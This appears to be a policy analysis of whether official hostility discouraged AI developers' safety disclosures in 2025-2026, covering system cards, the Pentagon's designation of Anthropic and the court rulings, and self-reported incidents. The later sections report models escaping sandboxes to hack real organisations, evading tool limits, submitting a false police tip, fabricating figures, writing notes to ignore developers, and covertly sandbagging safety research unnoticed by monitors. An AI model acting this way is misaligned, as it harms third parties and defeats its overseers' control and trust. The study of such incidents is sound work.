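| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known weapon | The model broke out of a sandbox and was less honest under pressure |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | The model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test reported | It refused malicious requests less often than any other model in a test without the usual extra safeguards |

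The cards in between show no obvious retreat either. Anthropic published the card for Claude Opus 4.5 about six weeks after Sacks's post and quickly corrected an error in it. The company had said that it trained the model only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a test of reasoning, when it had also used public test questions. The reported scores came from a separate set of questions that the model had not trained on, so few people were likely to notice the mistake if Anthropic had kept quiet. In February 2026 Anthropic added harder tests of its safeguards to the card for Claude Opus 4.6, alongside a broad alignment assessment. In April the card for Mythos Preview included an assessment of the model's possible welfare and a new, largely qualitative section, neither of which SB 53 requires.

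Anthropic also became more pessimistic about its models overall. In June it described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low", after correcting a summary that had mistakenly said "low" (Anthropic, 2026). By September it had raised its rating to "low". In May, after Sacks had accused it of using the blackmail study to frighten people, the company published an explanation of the model's behavior in that study. The Next Web (2026) found the explanation plausible but possibly incomplete.

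The main evidence of a retreat comes from Simula, a Norwegian research institute. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data, meaning data that contains questions or answers from tests later used to measure the model. It also found that Anthropic had added a safeguard that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks, without explicitly telling users. Finally, it found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark scores, because these depended on private test methods or very large amounts of computing power.

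Simula's researchers were most critical of Anthropic for reporting bad news beneath a reassuring headline. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 was worse than its predecessors at resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) and at handling conversations about self-harm. It also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found the model much more likely to undermine safety research.

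Anthropic's habit of softer wording is older than the official attacks, although such wording is one of the first things to expect from a company that attacks have made cautious. In May 2025, five months before Sacks's post, Anthropic summed up the alignment results for Opus 4 reassuringly in the same card that described the blackmail. Simula also found comparable declines in safety in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and judged that Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did. The omitted contamination details don't fit the theory well, because Sacks had never complained about them. A commercial motive is more likely, since those details bear on whether benchmark scores are inflated.

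The newest card, from November 2026, is largely consistent with this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found that it had sections on biological threats, hacking, misalignment risk and prompt injection, as well as an outside report on the model's capabilities. In one heading, he complains that "we are being gaslit" about a risk from the model's autonomy. That is a serious objection to Anthropic's judgement, but the company was evidently still addressing the topic.

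Disclosure laws such as SB 53 may explain part of this record, but several of Anthropic's admissions went beyond what that law requires on a minimal reading.

### Did rivals speak more softly?

The closest thing to a change of tone came from OpenAI in April 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. A week later, Fortune reported that OpenAI's policy chief thought AI companies "need to do a much better job" of talking about AI. Around the same time, its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and on keeping AI in the hands of a select few, and that OpenAI's "positive message will win over time."

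Altman was responding to violence and Dresser to a competitor, and neither mentioned pressure from officials. Altman also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, found the call for calm hollow because Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Investors also wanted a more optimistic message. In August Gavin Baker blamed Amodei's warnings for public hostility to AI and data centres, and Amodei replied that the public had stopped trusting the industry because it had not yet delivered the benefits it promised.

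Dresser's memo counts against the view that fear attracts customers. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for business customers, and its head of revenue evidently thought an optimistic message was the better sales pitch.

No executive or employee of a frontier developer appears to have said publicly that official hostility made the company withhold or soften a risk finding. This is only weak evidence that it never happened, because anyone who said so would be admitting that the company had hidden something and would risk provoking the officials it was trying to placate.

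OpenAI's safety reports also didn't follow its rhetoric, as its frank reporting on GPT-6 Astra later in 2026 showed. xAI did become less open over this period, at least by the Future of Life Institute's grades, but fear of Sacks is an unlikely reason, since xAI's owner was applauding him.

### Why Anthropic's defiance says little about other companies

Sacks attacked Anthropic because it was unusually outspoken, but unusually outspoken companies are also the least likely to be silenced by an attack. Suppose that publishing an embarrassing finding harms a developer by 0.1 on some scale, and that official hostility raises the harm to 0.2. A company that values candour at 0.4 publishes in both cases, and one that values it at 0.05 never publishes. Only a company in between, at say 0.15, publishes before the attack and stops afterwards. Someone who watches only the first company will therefore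 see no effect, even if many companies are like the third.

The blackmail study had also already embarrassed Anthropic, and hiding the next finding would not have undone that. The attacks may have lost the company little business, too. Its revenue was running at about $7 billion a year when Sacks posted and at $65 billion the following August, partly because of demand for its coding tools. A rival looking at those figures would be unlikely to conclude that criticism from the White House drives customers away. It might draw a different lesson from the sanctions the government imposed on Anthropic in 2026, whatever the reasons for them.

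Stronger evidence of deterrence would be a developer that published misalignment findings before October 2025, was not strongly committed to doing so, and then stopped without a rushed launch or new legal concern that could explain the change. OpenAI comes closest to meeting the first two conditions, but it kept publishing. Google and xAI had published so few such findings beforehand that even a strong deterrent would have had little visible effect on their reports.

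## Two US sanctions on Anthropic in 2026 and the court findings on chilled speech

In 2026 the US government went beyond criticism and twice restricted Anthropic's business. In February and March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. In June a Commerce Department order took Anthropic's two newest models offline for almost three weeks. Neither sanction punished Anthropic for publishing a system card, but both were large enough for a rival to take into account. The first also led a federal judge to rule on whether the government's actions would chill speech about AI.

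### A dispute over contract terms

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), national security users had looser rules than commercial customers and could use Claude for work such as offensive cyber operations. Two limits remained, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. These limits were only contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

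At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. That autumn it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two limits.

Anthropic's reasons were partly about risk. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He said the company's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". No published report started the dispute, but it did involve a developer telling a customer that its product was unsafe for a particular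 job.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said he had many other vendors "that have never raised" them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term and said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

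The next day Trump announced the federal ban, and Hegseth said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on March 3. Hegseth based it on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars overall in 2026. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures before her, which prevented much of this loss.

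### The district court's finding on chilled speech

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all of its claims. She did so without a trial because she found that the important facts were not in dispute. To win on the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show three things:

1. It had engaged in speech that the Constitution protects.
2. The government's actions would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing to speak.
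3. The speech was a substantial motivating factor in what the government did.

The government contested the first and third points but not the second. Besides Anthropic's evidence about its business, Lin cited amicus briefs (submissions from people who are not parties to a case). In one, 38 employees of major AI companies wrote that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the risks of frontier AI and how to reduce them. Trade associations for government contractors described cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and said their members feared similar treatment without any "findings or process".

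This finding supports the claim that officials can deter developers from speaking, but less strongly than it seems to. The legal test is how the government's actions would affect an ordinary speaker. A plaintiff can meet it without having fallen silent, which is sensible, since otherwise only people who had given in could sue. Lin therefore did not need evidence that any company had withheld a risk report, and she cited none. The 38 employees wrote about a threat to debate, while the trade associations wrote mostly about contracts. The government did not dispute the point, but that is little evidence of how companies behave, because its lawyers focused on arguing that speech had not caused the sanctions.

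The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, had remarked in April that Anthropic had not shown that its speech was chilled. The two courts were answering different questions. The D.C. Circuit was deciding whether to suspend the second designation while the case continued, which required Anthropic to show that it was itself suffering harm that a later victory could not repair. Anthropic was still speaking publicly, and had announced Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities the day before. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and refused to interfere with military purchasing during a conflict.

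Both statements can be true, since a sanction that would silence an ordinary company may still fail to silence one as outspoken as Anthropic.

Lin also concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government. A public example, she wrote, "operates by deterring third-party behavior", and the intended audience was presumably "other AI companies and defense contractors". At the hearing, she had asked the government's lawyer whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

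### Did the government punish speech or a refusal?

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. In the majority opinion, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion was "materially adverse" to the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion.

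Katsas relied on the timing of the Pentagon's actions. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still awarded it the $200 million agreement. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted against Anthropic only after the company rejected the contract term. Katsas acknowledged that Hegseth had used "pungent" language about the company's rhetoric, but thought the post was about the contract.

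Lin had read the same events differently. The two limits had been in place for two years, and the government's file contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on March 4, a day after the designation, he wrote to Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here".

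| | District court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who might sabotage a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product |
| Was Anthropic's speech protected? | Yes | Yes |
| How serious was the government's action? | It would chill a person of ordinary firmness | It was materially adverse |
| Why did the government act? | Largely because of Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
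| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The timing doesn't show whether the department was reacting to Anthropic's final refusal or to its public criticism, because both came in the same statement. Hegseth's ultimatum is the best evidence for Katsas's view, since it implied that Anthropic could avoid the designation by signing. Michael's memorandum is the best evidence for Lin's view, because it counted press coverage as a security risk, which a department worried only about a contract term had no reason to do.

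The courts were also judging somewhat different conduct. Katsas was reviewing an exclusion from Pentagon systems, while Lin was also reviewing the president's ban and Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The Pentagon may have dropped Claude over the contract, and officials may have made the punishment so broad and public because of the criticism.

### Where the two cases stand

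On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and had ignored his statements about Anthropic's ideology. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

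The government appealed Lin's March injunction in the San Francisco case, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) relays a WIRED report that both rulings could face years of appeals. For now, the designation that Lin set aside has no effect, and the one that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force. A developer assessing whether courts would protect it in a similar dispute therefore has one encouraging ruling and one discouraging one.

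### Anthropic's own words as evidence

Amodei's January essay on AI takes up nearly 90 pages of the file the government submitted to justify the designation, and a newspaper interview on the same subject takes up almost 50 more. Lin noted that Michael had cited Amodei's public statements as one reason for distrusting Anthropic.

Michael also relied on weaknesses that Anthropic's models share with other developers' models. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", that their behaviour can drift, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Developers who publish safety research describe similar problems. By the time of Lin's ruling, the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model and had stopped claiming that Anthropic could disable Claude mid-operation. Undisputed evidence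 showed that a deployed model does not change and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's majority gave more weight to how Anthropic trains its models. At one key step, Katsas wrote "As Anthropic admits" before stating that the company trains Claude not to do certain things. He quoted Anthropic's executives on the written constitution used in training and the "identity, character, values, and personality" it is meant to give the model. He added that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, including at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix that problem.

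Unpredictability was central to the majority's decision. Katsas wrote that the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended". The current version could not change, but this did not reassure him because each new version gets new training and the Pentagon, he wrote, "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad that Bot Mutiny links to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael said the question raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Developers can't report misuse unless they know how customers use their models, and this episode gives them a reason to ask fewer questions.

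Only one of the 16 amicus briefs listed in the D.C. Circuit's opinion supported the government. It came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. The institute's summary, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026), presents the case as a question of who controls lawful military operations and argues that the government may treat "uncertainty, conditionality, and private veto claims" as supply-chain concerns. That argument is mainly about contract limits, but "uncertainty" could easily extend to a developer's published admission that it can't explain some of its model's behavior.

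Thayer made a more moderate case after Lin's decision. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) agreed with her that invoking "national security" must not end judicial review, but argued that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Soldiers need to know whether their software will work. For the same reason, the Pentagon needs honest accounts of when a product fails more than most customers do, and it will get fewer of them if suppliers expect them to be quoted in a case against them.

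### What a rival could learn from the designation

If Katsas is right about the cause, a rival can publish whatever it likes as long as it signs the contract. On Lin's account, it can probably also object to a contract term, as long as it does so in private. In either case, a developer has no need to remove a hacking result or a deception test from a system card. Developers are most likely to withhold statements about what a model is not fit to do. A developer would find it awkward to accept "all lawful uses" a month after publishing evidence that its model misidentifies targets, so it may decide not to publish that evidence, or not to collect it.

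Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, thought Congress had written the law for deceptive acts of subversion, not for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The technology trade association CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in court, drew a similar conclusion in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority had held that a supplier's motives do not matter, so a company can become a supply-chain risk by openly enforcing a licence. Taken literally, this could apply to every AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Staying quiet about safeguards would give developers little protection, since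 everyone knows the safeguards exist, but describing them in detail gives an unfriendly official more to quote.

The size of the possible loss matters even if the risk is small. Suppose a developer believes that a public disagreement with officials has a 1% chance of leading to a sanction that costs it $3 billion. Its expected loss is $30 million, before legal fees. These numbers are invented, though $3 billion is in line with Anthropic's estimate of "multiple billions". Criticism from the White House in late 2025 had not led to a comparable financial loss. Lin found that Anthropic had no chance to correct the Pentagon's mistakes about its technology before the punishment began, and this lack of warning makes the risk harder to judge.

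Rivals' reactions were mixed. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic was losing its place there. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit "in their personal capacities", so the designation did not silence everyone who worked for a rival. No competing developer filed a brief under its own name, according to the court's list, but companies bidding for the same contracts had an obvious commercial reason to stay out of the case. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who had argued for transparency, also signed a brief supporting Anthropic.

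Anthropic published long system cards in April and June. This is some evidence against a chilling effect, though by then Lin's injunction was protecting the company from the broadest sanction.

Officials treated private disclosure much better. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies about Mythos before giving anyone outside the company access to it. On April 17, weeks after the government had labelled Anthropic a threat, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on the model, in talks the company called "productive and constructive." News reports at the time said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. Lin took this as a sign that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. A rival might also conclude that officials welcome bad news if it reaches them first, in private, and comes with a product they want. Disclosing risks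 this way would help defenders, as Ding's model of confidential reporting predicts, but the public would know less.

### The order of June 12

On June 12 Anthropic announced that it was disabling Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because the government had ordered it to cut off every user who was not a US national. The order followed another company's report of a way to bypass the models' safeguards. The administration argued that Anthropic had responded recklessly to the report. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. It restored both models on July 1.

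The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* inferred its likely legal basis, a 2018 export-control law, from media reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had issued the order. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent letters of this kind to chipmakers, usually about particular customers in or linked to China. The order to Anthropic covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States, which Just Security called unprecedented.

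It also came from an administration that had boasted in an executive order earlier that month of "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers. Just Security could find no clear reason why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, and reported speculation that the Pentagon dispute was a factor. The reason may have been less political. These were Anthropic's newest and most capable models, so a way round their safeguards could do more harm than the same flaw in a weaker system. And if Anthropic did respond badly to the report, its conduct may have worried officials more than the flaw did.

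Critics argue that developers learned from the order to share less. This is plausible, since two products were withdrawn soon after a weakness was reported. Developers miss many weaknesses themselves and depend on outsiders to find them. If a report can lead to a model's withdrawal, its developer has reason to give fewer people access, choose testers who won't publish, and keep the results from competitors. Developers also have a new reason to look for flaws in rivals' models and report them to officials.

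The order may also make it riskier to publish dangerous-capability results. In its June system card, Anthropic had said that biological risks required expanded safeguards. Once a developer has said publicly that a model would be dangerous without its safeguards, any way around them looks like an emergency. The same gap would cause less alarm in a model whose system card disclosed little, because nobody outside the company would know what the safeguards were preventing. If Just Security has identified the right law, the developer's published results would also be convenient evidence that a model might contribute to weapons development.

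By the administration's account, however, it was punishing a careless response. If so, a developer's safest course is to tell officials about a flaw early and fix it quickly, which would mean more disclosure, at least to the government. But rivals could not check this account because they had never seen the order. Just Security suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat, what a company must do about it, and whether other models were likely to have similar weaknesses. Without such guidance, a cautious rival has to prepare for both possibilities, and might brief officials more fully while publishing less.

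Later system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI still reported frank results on weapons and hacking, with no obvious retreat from disclosure, though disclosure laws may partly explain this. Any effect of the June order is more likely to appear in developers' agreements with outside testers, which specify who may look for ways around the safeguards and whom they may tell. Companies rarely publish these agreements.

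## Self-reported AI incidents and the investigations that followed in autumn 2026

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into the computer systems of three outside organisations. A month earlier, the government had let the company restore the two models it had withdrawn in June. OpenAI had admitted to a larger breach on July 21. By December the European Commission was reportedly preparing formal investigations of both companies. This is the closest case to the worry that official reactions discourage disclosure, because the developers reported their own failures and official action followed.

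### OpenAI and Hugging Face

During security tests in July, OpenAI models escaped the sandbox that should have kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly looking for answers to the tests. Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on July 16. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an alarm went off at OpenAI on July 19, staff connected it with Hugging Face on July 20, and the company told Hugging Face and the public on July 21.

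OpenAI came forward quickly once it knew, but it could hardly have counted on secrecy, since its victim had already announced the break-in and would presumably have kept looking for the culprit. The fuller account of August 26 is better evidence of candour. In it, OpenAI admitted that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security incident on July 5 had not understood what was happening. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot". METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published their own investigation the same day.

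Much of the pressure to publish came from the industry. Fortune (2026) described security researchers, executives and "just about everyone in the AI industry" urging OpenAI to share what it had learned. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI also argued, as sceptics would expect, that models this good at hacking could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. But many security experts thought basic precautions could have prevented a lot of these incidents, which reflects badly on the company that had them.

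On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe an unreleased model that wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore its developers' messages. Another model made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. The public learned of the oldest incident, from the previous October, about eleven months after it happened.

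OpenAI now gave itself six business days to publish straightforward cases, 12 to publish cases that needed a minor investigation, and longer for complex ones involving other organisations. Employees who wanted to disclose an incident could appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overruled them. Kai Chen, a research lead on the alignment team, said the company was doing this voluntarily because there was "no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards".

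### Anthropic searches its own records

Two days after OpenAI's July announcement, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar escapes. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) commended OpenAI for publishing and encouraged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which Claude had attacked real organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the attacks.

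In July Anthropic blamed the set-up more than the models. Six weeks later, in a follow-up titled *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it judged the models more harshly and called their actions misaligned. It also disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, which the first search had missed. Staff came across the overlooked records while assembling material for METR, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still attacked after researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation.

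OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to look for the same fault in its own tests and publish what it found. Anthropic did this despite OpenAI's troubles, which suggests that fear of the consequences did not govern its behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic had hoped that its own openness would start a "race to the top" of this kind, though this time OpenAI went first. Anthropic also benefited from the comparison, because it could point out that OpenAI's models had used an unknown security flaw to escape, while its own had used access that had been left open, and that its newest model had stopped once it identified a target as real.

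### The October report and the false police tip

The next report concerned smaller failures. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, the company described four kinds of behaviour:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
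- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool it uses to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request, and gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have. It had notified every agency involved and briefed the White House.

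The Philadelphia police then identified themselves as one of the agencies. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 had been inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was the department's site for unsolved murders, where Claude filled in a tip form. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and claimed to remember someone in the area who matched the description. Anthropic had forbidden Claude to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The tip went to spam and no detective saw it.

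CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, two days before publicly disclosing the incident. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Detection accounted for 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police. Anthropic disclosed the incident publicly nine business days after discovering it. If OpenAI's new timetable runs from discovery, that would be late for a straightforward case but on time for one that needed a minor investigation.

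Police officials met Anthropic's representatives afterwards, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). The federal reaction is less clear. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems, but Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions only the briefing. If the White House did issue a directive, it was much more useful than a charge of fear-mongering, because companies could act on it.

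Anthropic may have had a political reason to report quickly. On September 29, the day after it found the tip, Amodei and other technology leaders met President Trump and signed what Trump called a "constitution" for policing themselves. He described it as only "morally binding", but hiding an incident involving the police after signing it would have been awkward.

### The European Commission's questions

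On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office had sent both companies requests for information about the summer's break-ins. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the questions covered topics such as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, adds that the office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

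On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Two days later they had still not opened. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission reportedly wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

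The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, so its maximum fine would be almost $2 billion on that basis, though a calculation based on the previous year's sales would give much less. A fine is far from certain, because the AI Act exempts research activities and both companies' incidents happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the law covered such incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

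### Anger at delay and penalties for reporting

The Philadelphia police were angry about what Claude had done and about how late they heard of it. Such anger gives a developer reason to watch its models more closely and report incidents sooner. But if a developer's own report leads to an investigation that could not have begun without it, the developer has reason to keep quiet next time, even if the investigators are right to open it.

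A simple calculation separates the two effects. Suppose an incident costs a developer *D* if it reports promptly, and a larger amount *H* if it hides the incident and someone else exposes it. If the chance of exposure is *p*, reporting is cheaper when

*D* < *p* × *H*

Suppose, using invented figures, that reporting an incident costs a developer $10 million (*D*) and being exposed for concealing it costs $50 million (*H*). The developer then does better to report any incident with more than a 20% chance of coming out. If officials punish concealment harder and raise *H* to $100 million, that threshold falls to 10%. If they instead investigate companies because of what they reported, raising *D* to $20 million while *H* stays at $50 million, the threshold rises to 40%.

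The chance of exposure was high for the Hugging Face breach, which the victim had already announced, so OpenAI would have had good reason to disclose it even if it expected an investigation. The chance was probably low for Anthropic's break-ins, since the organisations it reached had noticed nothing, and close to zero for a tip in a spam folder. Reports of that last kind are the easiest to discourage, and they tell outsiders about small failures before a model does something worse.

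The police complained that Anthropic had not told them sooner, which should encourage developers to report promptly. But the complaint also gave developers a reason not to report at all, since the police could complain only because Anthropic had told them. A developer that said nothing would almost certainly have faced no complaint. Neither company had the kind of protection that aviation gives to people who report their own errors.

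The Commission's questions are closer to the kind of reaction that discourages disclosure, at least for Anthropic. A rival that had similar break-ins in its records but had never searched them would have given the Commission nothing to ask about. But EU law already obliges developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, so hiding one also carries a legal risk. And if the AI Office wrote to the companies because their voluntary documents contained too little information, the next developer could conclude that it should disclose more.

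What developers learn from these cases will depend on how the Commission treats the companies' candour. It could count prompt reporting in their favour, or ask other developers whether they have searched their own test records as Anthropic did. Asking would raise *p* for everyone and make silence less comfortable. If the Commission only uses the published reports as a list of offences, companies will have a strong reason to include less detail in future reports.

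### A lawsuit that cites the companies' own warnings

On November 12, the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

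This is a private lawsuit, so it isn't evidence of official hostility, but it can discourage speech in a similar way. The Pentagon's file against Anthropic had already included Amodei's essay on AI, and now plaintiffs with the opposite aim were also using executives' warnings against their companies. A cautious company lawyer would probably be quicker to tone down the chief executive's next essay than to change the results in a system card. The deterrent is also weaker because the nonprofits sued five companies, not just the two that the Commission had questioned, and a developer that expects to be sued whatever it says has less reason to keep quiet.

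An earlier suit, which ABC News noted in October, is more closely tied to incident reporting. In it, an AI safety group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's detailed account of what went wrong could help the group's case, though Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI said anything.

### What the companies published next

Both companies kept making disclosures after the Commission's questions became public. On October 23 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), about an incident that Britain's AI Security Institute had reported in August. The institute had tested Mythos 5's hacking skills with internet access deliberately switched on, which was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute, which has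 since changed its practice, released an independent report alongside Anthropic's assessment. In this case, a government body had been open about problems in its own tests, and the developer responded with more disclosure.

On November 4, OpenAI disclosed in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that its staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when they asked it to help with some safety research. To test this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research.

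That is a fall of more than a third, and the matching makes harder tasks an unlikely explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI conceded that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Instead, Astra did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, but OpenAI could not find the exact cause.

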